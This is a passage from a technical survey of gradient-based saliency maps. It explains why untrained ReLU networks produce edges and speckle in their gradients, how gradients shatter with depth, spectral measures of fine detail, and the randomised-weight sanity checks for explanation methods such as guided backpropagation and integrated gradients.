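The gradient is 1 in both the dark and bright areas, although the bright area is five times as bright. It differs only at the four pixels around the edge, because they feed the two columns of units that the edge turned off. The edge therefore appears in the gradient even though the filter is untrained.

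If we reverse the sign of every weight, the units in both flat areas turn off and only those in the two columns at the edge turn on. The gradient is then zero everywhere except at the same four pixels, where it is −2, −4, 1 and 3, so the map is an outline on a blank background.

The outline doesn't measure how strong an edge is. Raising the bright side from 5 to 50 leaves the map unchanged, because the same units are off. Lowering it to 1.2 keeps every unit on, so the edge disappears from the map. The original filter also misses the edge in the mirror image, where the bright half is on the left, because no unit turns off there. A layer with many random filters will detect most strong edges with at least one of them.

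This effect requires both the ReLU and the shared weights. Without the ReLU, every pixel away from the border would have a gradient of 1, and the map would be blank. Without shared weights, a linear model's gradient is just its weights, so a random linear model gives white noise with no trace of the picture, as Adebayo and colleagues note.

SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also gave edge-like maps for this network. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that a similar principle might hold for stacked layers, but did not prove it. Outlines may be weaker in deeper networks, because the final sum in this network gives every unit the same importance, whereas in a deep network each unit receives a different derivative from the layers above. If these derivatives are independent random numbers with mean zero, the flat areas fill with speckle, whose variance at each pixel is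 proportional to the sum of the squared weights leading to active units. In the example, this sum is 21 in the flat areas and 5 at the last dark pixel before the edge. The edge therefore appears only as a strip where the speckle's standard deviation is about half that in the flat areas.

### How depth shatters the gradient

The derivatives passed back from later layers become less regular as a network gets deeper. To study this in a simpler setting than images, Balduzzi and colleagues built random networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

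In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit turns on when the input passes the unit's threshold, which adds the unit's weight to the derivative. As the input rises, the derivative changes by a small random step at each threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this random walk approaches Brownian motion as the layer gets wider. Neighbouring inputs activate almost the same units, so their derivatives are almost the same.

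With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. Such gradients are called shattered. The 24-layer result in *Differential Functionalism* comes from a recent rerun of this experiment. In the rerun, gradients at neighbouring inputs were still almost perfectly correlated at depth 2.

The gradient is a sum over paths through the network. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are random and independent with mean zero, the products for two different paths are uncorrelated. The covariance of the gradients at two inputs therefore depends only on the paths that are active at both inputs.

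Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if coin flips had decided. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so each layer halves the proportion of shared paths. After L layers the correlation is

(1/4)ᴸ / (1/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Very similar inputs share more units than this, but small differences also accumulate. If 95% of the active units in each layer stay on when the input changes slightly, the same count gives a correlation of 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29 after 24 layers and 0.08 after 50.

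Skip connections, such as the shortcuts in a ResNet, slow this decline because no ReLU can block the gradient that passes through them. In the simplest case, half of the gradient's variance at each layer comes through the skip connection and half through the weights. The gradients at two inputs share all of the first half and half of the second, or three quarters of the variance. Their correlation still falls exponentially with the number of layers L, as (3/4)ᴸ, and is about 0.06 after ten layers.

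Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input to mean zero and variance one across a batch of examples. In networks with skip connections, it changes the decline in correlation to roughly 1/√L. Signals in these networks grow from block to block, and normalisation shrinks the later blocks' contributions relative to the signal the skip connections carry. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predicted a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each block's contribution by 0.1.

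They found the same contrast in untrained convolutional networks applied to CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. In two-layer networks, groups of photographs had visibly similar gradients. At 50 layers, this similarity disappeared in the network without skip connections but remained in the ResNet.

The coin-flip assumption holds on average in networks with batch normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it, units in deeper layers respond more and more alike to different inputs, until most units in the fiftieth layer are either always on or always off. A unit that is always on is effectively linear, so it adds no jumps. The 1/2ᴸ rule therefore overstates the shattering in a deep network without batch normalisation.

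The theory also applies only to random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on training as an open question. They showed that it can be avoided at the start by pairing each ReLU with a second one that receives the negated input and giving the two opposite weights, which makes the network exactly linear before training. This let them train networks of about 200 layers without skip connections. The design would also help separate architecture from learning, because any jump in the gradient of such a network must have appeared during training.

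### Measuring fine detail in a saliency map

Shattering describes how the gradient changes from one input to the next, while speckle in a saliency map is variation between pixels within a single gradient. Speckle can occur without shattering, as in a random linear model, which has the same speckled map for every input.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) connect the function's spectrum to the map's spatial spectrum. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so moving across the picture is a little like moving gradually through a range of inputs. If the function bends sharply somewhere in that range, the map should change sharply too, as it did where the edge switched units in the filter example. They prove that, for such data, the high-frequency end of the function's spectrum carries over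 to the map's spatial spectrum. The proof covers one training image and one explained image, and approximates the network by a kernel method, which builds a function from similarities to training examples. Because of these simplifications, their experiments are better evidence than the theorem of how real networks behave.

To measure the fine detail in a map, they defined its expected frequency as

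EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω, averaged over all directions. Smooth maps have a low expected frequency and speckled maps a high one. They replaced the gradient values with ranks before computing it, so the overall size of the gradient has no influence.

They then trained networks that differed only in how sharply their activation function bends. In place of the ReLU, they used the softplus function,

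softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

which closely approximates a ReLU blurred with a Gaussian. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the rise gets steeper as β grows, until the function becomes a ReLU. At β = 0.9, the slope goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as z goes from about −2.4 to 2.4.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a bound that shows why replacing ReLU with softplus should steady the gradient. For a single unit with weights w, moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most d‖w‖² times the activation function's largest curvature, which is β/4 for softplus. ReLU has no finite bound of this form because its slope jumps at zero.

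Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of three to five layers, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and two resolutions of Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). They used ten random seeds for each dataset. Networks with smoothed ReLUs learn more slowly, so the researchers stopped each run at a fixed validation accuracy of 80% for Fashion-MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for Imagenette. Expected frequency rose with β on all four datasets.

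They also measured how much other explanation methods change the expected frequency of the plain gradient, and called this difference the explanation gap. The table gives their results for Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10⁴.

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Smoothed (β = 0.9): expected frequency | Smoothed: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
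| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Smoothing the ReLU before training roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, a larger reduction than any method achieved on the ReLU network after training. The activation function therefore strongly influences the fine detail in these networks' gradients. However, the smooth gradient describes the retrained network, not the ReLU network it replaced, so retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

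The gap is a limited measure of faithfulness. It is zero for the plain gradient by definition. It also compares only two summary numbers, so two maps that highlight different parts of a picture can have a gap of zero if they are equally fine-grained.

When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the accuracy limit and trained for about 200 epochs, the link between β and fine detail was less clear, and the smoother networks had lower validation accuracy. They take the drop in accuracy as a sign that the networks need fine detail. But they note that ReLU networks have better-established initialisation and converge better, which could explain some of the drop.

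Depth had little effect on the spectrum, skip connections had only a slight one, and batch normalisation strengthened the fine detail considerably. The batch normalisation result fits the theory of shattering, since normalisation keeps units switching. The results for depth and skip connections seem to conflict with the theory, as Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge for skip connections. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because they measured differences between pixels in trained networks, while Balduzzi and colleagues measured differences between inputs in untrained ones. The main networks in Mehrpanah and colleagues' study were also shallow and had no normalisation, and the 1/2ᴸ rule is least reliable for such networks.

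The prediction failed for a vision transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two versions on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smooth alternative. The expected frequency was slightly lower with ReLU (0.239) than with GELU (0.248), so one can't assume that a smooth activation function gives a smoother map in every architecture.

Replacing the ReLUs in a trained network with softplus, a smooth approximation whose sharpness is set by β, separates the effect of the ReLUs' sharpness from the effect of training with them. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) introduced this replacement to smooth explanations, and a lower β gives smoother maps. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports that the replacement hardly changes the outputs and the ordinary attributions, but makes the gradients along the path from a baseline image to the input image more similar.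 These results are compatible only for a suitable β, since a large β leaves the network almost unchanged and a very small one changes its function. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead trained networks with softplus from the start, and found that their explanations varied less when noise was added to the image.

### Differentiation amplifies fast variation and averaging suppresses it

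Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each sinusoidal component by its frequency, so even a faint ripple in a network's function can dominate its gradient. In f(x) = sin x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the ripple changes the function by at most 0.01, but the derivative is cos x + 10 cos(1000x), where the ripple's term has ten times the amplitude of the other.

Averaging over noisy inputs does the opposite and shrinks high-frequency components the most. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, averaging multiplies a component of angular frequency ω by e^(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.003, the ripple's part of the slope shrinks from 10 to about 0.1, while the cos x part hardly changes.

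*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* gives the general result. For a function f and a noise distribution p, with Fourier transforms f̂ and p̂, the averaged gradient is

E[∇f(x + noise)] = ∫ 2πiω f̂(ω) p̂(ω) dω

up to a phase that depends on the position x. The factor ω comes from differentiation and favours high frequencies, while p̂ comes from the averaging and removes them. Together they form a band-pass filter, which mainly lets through a middle range. These are frequencies of the function, not spatial frequencies.

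The noise level determines which range of frequencies gets through, and more noise shifts that range lower. The same work proves that, in a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, changing the noise level can reverse which of two pixels appears more important. Choosing the noise level by how sensible the map looks therefore also determines which part of the function the map shows.

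The gradient of a single ReLU unit with respect to its input is the unit's weight vector w when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so the average gradient over noisy inputs is w times the probability that the unit is on. This probability changes gradually as the input moves past the threshold, much like the slope of softplus. Adding noise to the input therefore has much the same effect on one unit as using a smoother activation function, though not necessarily on a whole network.

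### Is the fine detail noise?

Some researchers regard the fine detail in a gradient as noise that hides the explanation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) justifies averaging on the grounds that the gradient changes erratically between near-identical images, which it associates especially with ReLUs. The same erratic changes led Smilkov and colleagues to propose SmoothGrad. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue instead that the fine detail reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information, and that smoothing it away therefore explains a different, simpler function.

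*Saliency strikes back* gives the most direct evidence that the fine detail is dispensable. It compares how well different versions of the gradient predict how a trained ResNet50's output changes when its input changes. Gradients without their high spatial frequencies predicted this almost as well as the full gradient, and better than zero, shuffled or random gradients. Removing these frequencies also improved faithfulness scores, which measure how the output responds when pixels are removed or inserted in the order a saliency map ranks them.

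The strength of the prediction test depends on the input perturbations it uses. To first order, the output changes by the sum over pixels of the gradient times the perturbation. The same sum can be written over spatial frequencies, where a perturbation with little fine detail gives almost no weight to the gradient's fine detail, so it can't be used to check whether that detail is right.

For example, averaging neighbouring pairs in the small network's gradient (2, −2, −1, 1) gives zero everywhere. If all four inputs rise by 0.1, the score stays the same, as both the full and smoothed gradients predict. If only the third input falls by 0.1, the score rises by 0.1, but the smoothed gradient still predicts no change. The network computes differences between neighbours, and smoothing across pixels removes that information.

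There is also some evidence that fine detail in the image helps explanations. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that perturbs the coarse and fine parts of an image separately and accumulates gradients over the results. The method was tested on five ImageNet architectures, with each map scored by how the output recovers as the highest-ranked pixels are inserted. The best setting emphasised the fine part on two of the five, and the best and worst settings differed by 19 to 36% in score. This result doesn't fit a general rule that high frequencies are noise. However, the experiment perturbs the images and doesn't filter the gradient, so it doesn't show that the fine detail of a plain gradient is useful.

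The two sides also use different standards of faithfulness. The explanation gap treats the exact derivative as correct, so by that measure smoothing can only reduce faithfulness. Insertion and removal scores involve large changes to the picture, and a derivative at one point may be a poor guide to their effects. A smoothed map can therefore be more faithful by insertion and removal scores even though it is less faithful to the exact derivative.

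In the small network, lowering the third input from 2 to 1.9 raises the score by 0.1, as the gradient of −1 predicts. Lowering it from 2 to 0 raises the score by 6, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of only 2. The slope is −1 from 2 to 1 and −5 from 1 to 0, so the average slope of −3 predicts the rise of 6 exactly. This supports averaging the gradient over the input values one cares about, but not blurring a map across its pixels, which mixes the derivatives for different pixels.

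So the fine detail in a plain gradient is not an error, but it may be irrelevant to changes of the size a reader has in mind, and it may not come from training. *Saliency strikes back* reports that high-frequency power in the gradient jumps at each max-pooling layer of a trained ResNet50, and that an untrained one shows a similar trend. A fine-grained map is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to rely on fine detail.

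Training also affects the gradient, since adversarial training makes it sparser although the ReLUs stay the same. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* illustrates this with a ResNet50. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) suggest a possible reason. They prove that a model's gradients lie close to the directions in which real images vary if the model is more robust to changes in the other directions. Ordinary training does little to encourage this robustness, because natural photographs hardly vary in those other directions. Part of the speckle may therefore reflect how the network would respond to changes that rarely occur in natural photographs.

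Removing speckle also does not guarantee that what remains is relevant to the picture. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used images made of two blocks, with the useful signal in only one. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks also highlighted the other block, because the signal appeared there in other images in the dataset. This misleading pattern comes from training, and smoothing the map would not remove it because it covers a whole block.

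## Testing whether an explanation method responds to the weights

The architecture can leave a grid, noise and outlines in a gradient before any training. To test whether an explanation method shows anything more, one can apply it to a trained network and to a copy with random weights, then compare the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues turned this comparison into a standard procedure, the randomised-weight test. Trained and random networks compute very different functions, so a method that gives nearly the same map for both can't show what the network learned.

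### Randomising the weights

The experimenter makes a saliency map for one image and one class, replaces some of the trained weights with random ones, makes a second map for the same image and class, and measures how similar the maps are. There are three versions of the test:

- Cascading randomisation starts with the layer that outputs the class scores and moves down towards the image. Each step randomises one more layer, until none of the trained weights are left.
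- Independent randomisation changes one layer and leaves all the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.
- Full randomisation replaces every weight at once and gives a single comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. They also reset the biases and the batch normalisation variables, which also change during training.

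They compared the maps with three kinds of score. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value and correlates the ranks. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. The third score correlates the two maps' histograms of edge directions (HOG). As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and every average score was within 0.002 of zero. Flaws in the scores and in the top-down order of the cascade can still change which methods appear to do well.

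The experimenter must also decide whether to keep the signs of the map's values. If a pixel's value goes from 3 to −3, brightening the pixel now lowers the score instead of raising it. A signed comparison shows this as a complete reversal, but a comparison of absolute values shows no change. Adebayo and colleagues computed the rank correlation both ways.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

The companion test compares the maps from two copies of a network. One copy is trained on the correct labels, and the other is trained on shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of them, which it can only do by memorising. As in the CT scan example, a method that gives the same maps for both copies explains nothing about how images relate to their labels.

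The accuracy threshold ensures that training has changed the weights. Without it, a network that failed to fit the shuffled labels might be little different from an untrained one, and the test would in effect repeat the comparison with random weights. The test requires a full training run for each network. Adebayo and colleagues used it only on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST.

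### The original results

Adebayo and colleagues ran the randomised-weight test on the same small networks and on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 steps.

| Method | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost unchanged |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost unchanged |
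| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Image still recognisable, signs scrambled |

In one example, an X-ray of a child's hand from a dataset for estimating bone age, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and from one with completely random weights were practically indistinguishable. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM also failed the test with shuffled labels, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which extends both tests to networks that locate objects.

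The plain gradient changes when the weights are randomised because backpropagation multiplies by the weights of every layer, including their signs. In Grad-CAM, randomising the upper layers changes how much each feature map contributes, and randomising lower layers changes the feature maps themselves. Guided Grad-CAM hardly changes because it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

A method can pass this test even if its maps are full of structure caused by the architecture. Suppose two unrelated gradients have normally distributed values and share the strongest grid that a single size-3, stride-2 layer can leave, with typical sizes in the ratio 2 : 1.4 : 1.4 : 1 at its four repeating positions. Their signed correlation is zero, and the ordinary correlation of their absolute values is only about 0.09, even though the grid is in the same place in both. Passing the test shows that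 the method responds to the weights, but not that a particular pattern in its map came from training.

### Why guided backpropagation hardly responds to later layers

Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, according to Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Their argument starts with a small patch of the image, y, and the filters that look at it. Filter i has weights wᵢ, and a derivative vᵢ arrives at it from the layer above. The two methods give the patch these values:

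plain gradient: Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ, over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ, over the same filters

A ReLU is on only if its filter's weight vector is at less than a right angle to the patch. Guided backpropagation adds these vectors with positive multipliers only, so their sum is also at less than a right angle to the patch. The plain gradient adds some of them and subtracts others.

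For example, take a patch of two pixels, y = (2, 1), and eight filters of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle. Four of them are on:

| Active filter | v | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | (−0.71, −0.71) | blocked |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | blocked |
| Sum | | (−0.41, 1) | (1, 1) |

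If we reverse the sign of every v, the score changes sign and the plain gradient flips from (−0.41, 1) to (0.41, −1). Guided backpropagation gives (1.41, 0). The guided results before and after the reversal are both within 27 degrees of the patch's direction, although the layer above has the opposite effect after the reversal.

With many random filters, the agreement becomes much closer. Suppose that all the weights are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation c. The parts of the active filters that point sideways cancel on average, which leaves

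E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

The average of max(v, 0) is c/√(2π), so N filters add up to about N(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖, which is a rescaled copy of the patch. Overlapping patches combine into an approximate copy of the image if they have similar overall brightness. The class affects only the v values, whose positive parts have the same average for every class. For the plain gradient, v averages zero, so the image cancels out and the map is close to random noise.

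The reconstruction also depends on the small filters of convolutional networks, because recovering a small patch takes fewer filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to recover a 3×3 colour patch with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognisable picture of a cat, but a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The architecture and the modified backward rule together therefore produce the clear picture without any training.

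Training does affect the maps somewhat. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation recovered fine detail across the whole image in a random VGG-16, while in the trained network much of the background was missing. They suggest that the trained filters respond only to certain kinds of patch, such as those with edges, and block the rest. To find out which layers matter, they combined trained and random layers. Randomising only the later, fully connected layers barely changed the trained network's map, but randomising only the first convolutional layer made it blurry.

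This last result conflicts with the original study, where the maps also stayed the same when early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps and traced the discrepancy to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. The finding should therefore be narrowed to say that guided backpropagation hardly responds to the later layers but does respond to the early ones.

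The later layers decide between the classes, so a method that ignores them should give similar maps for different classes. Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images by comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The maps differed much more for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

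They also noticed grid-like textures in ResNet-50 and suspected the skip connections. But ResNet-50, unlike VGG-16, also has strided convolutions with uneven overlap, which could explain the textures equally well.

### Other methods with modified backward rules

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several methods that the original study had not tested. Many of these belong to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions. A popular version, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies by a matrix without negative entries.

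Multiplying many such matrices usually erases the differences between starting vectors. Suppose that each layer passes two thirds of a unit's relevance to one unit below and one third to another:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) |

After four layers, the relevance hardly depends on which unit it came from. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same vector. The top layer can then only change the scale or sign of the map. The plain gradient avoids this because its matrices also contain negative weights.

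To measure the effect, they replaced the relevance at the top of the network with random vectors and compared the results in lower layers. On a six-layer network, the typical cosine similarity for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999. On VGG-16, they also compared each method's maps for the correct class and a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1 for methods that converged in this way and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a picture with both a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule produced almost identical maps for the two animals.

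Of the modified rules Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT passed. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and mixes positive and negative relevance as it propagates them back toward the input. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule in the same way. Both remove negative terms, which pulls the result towards the input at each layer. They extend Nie and colleagues' finding to any weight distribution that favours no direction, and show that alignment in one layer helps alignment in the next. In VGG-16, the maps followed the input more closely with random weights than with trained ones.

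They also set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional kernel. The maps then lost much of their content, so these methods do respond to some changes in the later layers. Zheng and colleagues treat this as evidence against the rank-1 explanation, but the test may not be fair, because Sixt and colleagues' proof excludes some matrices with zero columns, and such drastic pruning could produce those matrices.

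Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show what information the network uses from the input, and are not importance scores. This interpretation fits the absence of background from trained networks' maps. But the maps are still unsuitable for explaining why the network chose one class over another, because they barely depend on the class.

One possible remedy is to compare classes directly. Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every class and let the classes compete for each pixel, which helps existing methods pass the randomisation tests. Sixt and colleagues examined a related remedy for LRP that subtracts the map for the other classes. Subtracting made the maps more class-specific but did not stop the matrices from converging.

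### The objection about signs

Integrated gradients still look like the image after the weights are randomised because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline. Randomising the weights changes the gradient but not this difference. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get an attribution of zero whatever the weights are.

Adebayo and colleagues first presented their findings in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which claimed that random and trained networks give visually and quantitatively similar explanations. In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis. They had both helped invent integrated gradients, and they limited their reply to that method and to MNIST.

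Their objections concern the signs and the black pixels. About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two maps agree that these pixels have zero importance. If two maps without negative values share a proportion k of zeros and are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is approximately

3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

For k = 0.8 this is 0.98, which explains why the workshop paper found correlations close to 1.

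Sundararajan and Taly repeated the measurement on 50 images. When they used absolute values and only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. They traced the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the image, since multiplying the same image by two random vectors gave products with a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. In one example, parts of the digit 8 switched from positive to negative as more of the network was randomized.

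Adebayo and colleagues addressed this criticism in their full study by reporting the rank correlation with and without signs. Both sides agree that the signed values change, which largely settles the dispute about measurement. The remaining question is how to display the maps. A reader who sees only magnitudes will still recognise the digit and may mistake it for something the network learned. Sundararajan and Taly accept that researchers need better ways to show these maps, and they do not argue that integrated gradients are trustworthy in general.

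Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, isolated the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out. They randomised an Inception network from the top, with ten random draws at each step. From the third step on, maps without the multiplier looked random, while maps with it still showed the image and had almost twice the SSIM. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions after the first step. They recommend comparing maps made with and without the multiplier. However, maps without the multiplier no longer satisfy completeness, so their values do not add up to the change in the score.

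They then ran the test on BERT, a language model, after training it to recognise positive and negative film reviews. The explanations changed as soon as the top layer was random, with or without the multiplier. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up its values over this list to score the word. Positive and negative values largely cancel in the sum, so no visible pattern carries over from the input. The difference between images and text therefore comes partly from how researchers display the explanation.

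### The objection about tasks

A map can also stay the same because the correct map is the same for the trained and random networks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, in which case the two maps agree even if the explanation method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this could explain part of guided backpropagation's failure, and that ImageNet pictures, which usually have one centred object, may cause the same problem.

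They describe it as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of the network with that of the task. They propose averaging over all the tasks t from which an image x could have come:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (Map(x; Mₜ) − Map(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. A method is insensitive to the network only if this difference is close to zero for a wide range of tasks.

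Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture:

- Some MNIST digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete.
- Some digits had a rectangle or circle next to them. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99% accuracy.
- Pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, appeared together, and only one of the two determined the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

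In all three cases, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed. For the pairs, the trained network's map highlighted only the relevant picture, while a random network's map highlighted both. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason from this test to prefer it to guided backpropagation. They add that the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

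Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps rather than measured similarities, but it fits what Nie and colleagues found. They compared a fully trained network with a fully random one, so the early layers differed as well as the late ones. Early layers can learn to block an irrelevant picture, and guided backpropagation would show this. The experiments do not show that the map responds to the last layers, or that it would change if it were computed for a different class in the same network. A map can therefore depend on training and still fail to explain a particular decision.

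The objection also does not help someone who uses guided backpropagation on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. There, the maps may be similar because the method ignores the later layers or because both networks respond to the only object in the picture. Either way, the map is not evidence of what the network learned. A picture with two objects from different classes is more informative, because a correct map should change with the class being explained.

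### Recent uses

The finding that guided backpropagation fails still holds for the later layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such explanations, treats this failure as the best-known result of the original study. The finding against integrated gradients holds only for how the map looks, because the method's signed values do respond to the weights. The guide calls both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

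Guided backpropagation fails the test but has done well on other measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared methods on a VGG16 trained on ImageNet by how often the highest-scoring point of a map lay on the object. It did so in 88% of images with guided backpropagation at a well-chosen layer, 80% with integrated gradients and 46% with random maps. The paper's own best method reached 94%. However, a method can often locate an object just by tracing outlines.

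For vision transformers, the result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps from several explanation methods before and after full randomisation of a transformer that produces its own explanation maps. Integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.63. The built-in map had a similarity of 0.96, which on its own would suggest a clear failure, but the 10% of patches it ranked highest before and after randomisation overlapped by only 0.11, about what chance would give. Two other methods, one based on attention weights and one on randomly masking the image, had similarities close to 1, although their patch rankings also changed.

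Other recent studies vary the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a transformer from the top and reports low similarity, though the ordinary correlation was higher than the rank correlation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomises all the weights at once to check a method whose maps resemble the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet images, the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.28, and the highlighted regions hardly overlapped. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and measures the change as one minus the absolute correlation. This measure counts a map whose signs all flip as unchanged, so the objection about signs still applies.

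Two maps can also look similar even though the method computed them differently. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and randomised networks. This distance distinguished the two networks even where their maps looked alike. The backward pass can therefore respond to the weights while the map, which adds up all the paths ending at each pixel, loses most of the difference.

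## Scoring the randomised-weight test so that noise does not win

A method passes the randomised-weight test if its maps for the trained and randomised networks differ enough. A program that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would pass, because no two of its maps would match. The plain gradient gives the same map each time it is computed for the same network, but shattering can make the gradient of a deep ReLU network so much like white noise that almost any change to the weights scrambles it, which gives it a similar advantage.

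### How noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, traced the problem to the similarity score. For the same small window in two maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a map's mean in the window, σ² is its variance and σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. For maps scaled to the range from 0 to 1, their usual values are 0.01² and 0.03², according to Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, so C₂ = 0.0009.

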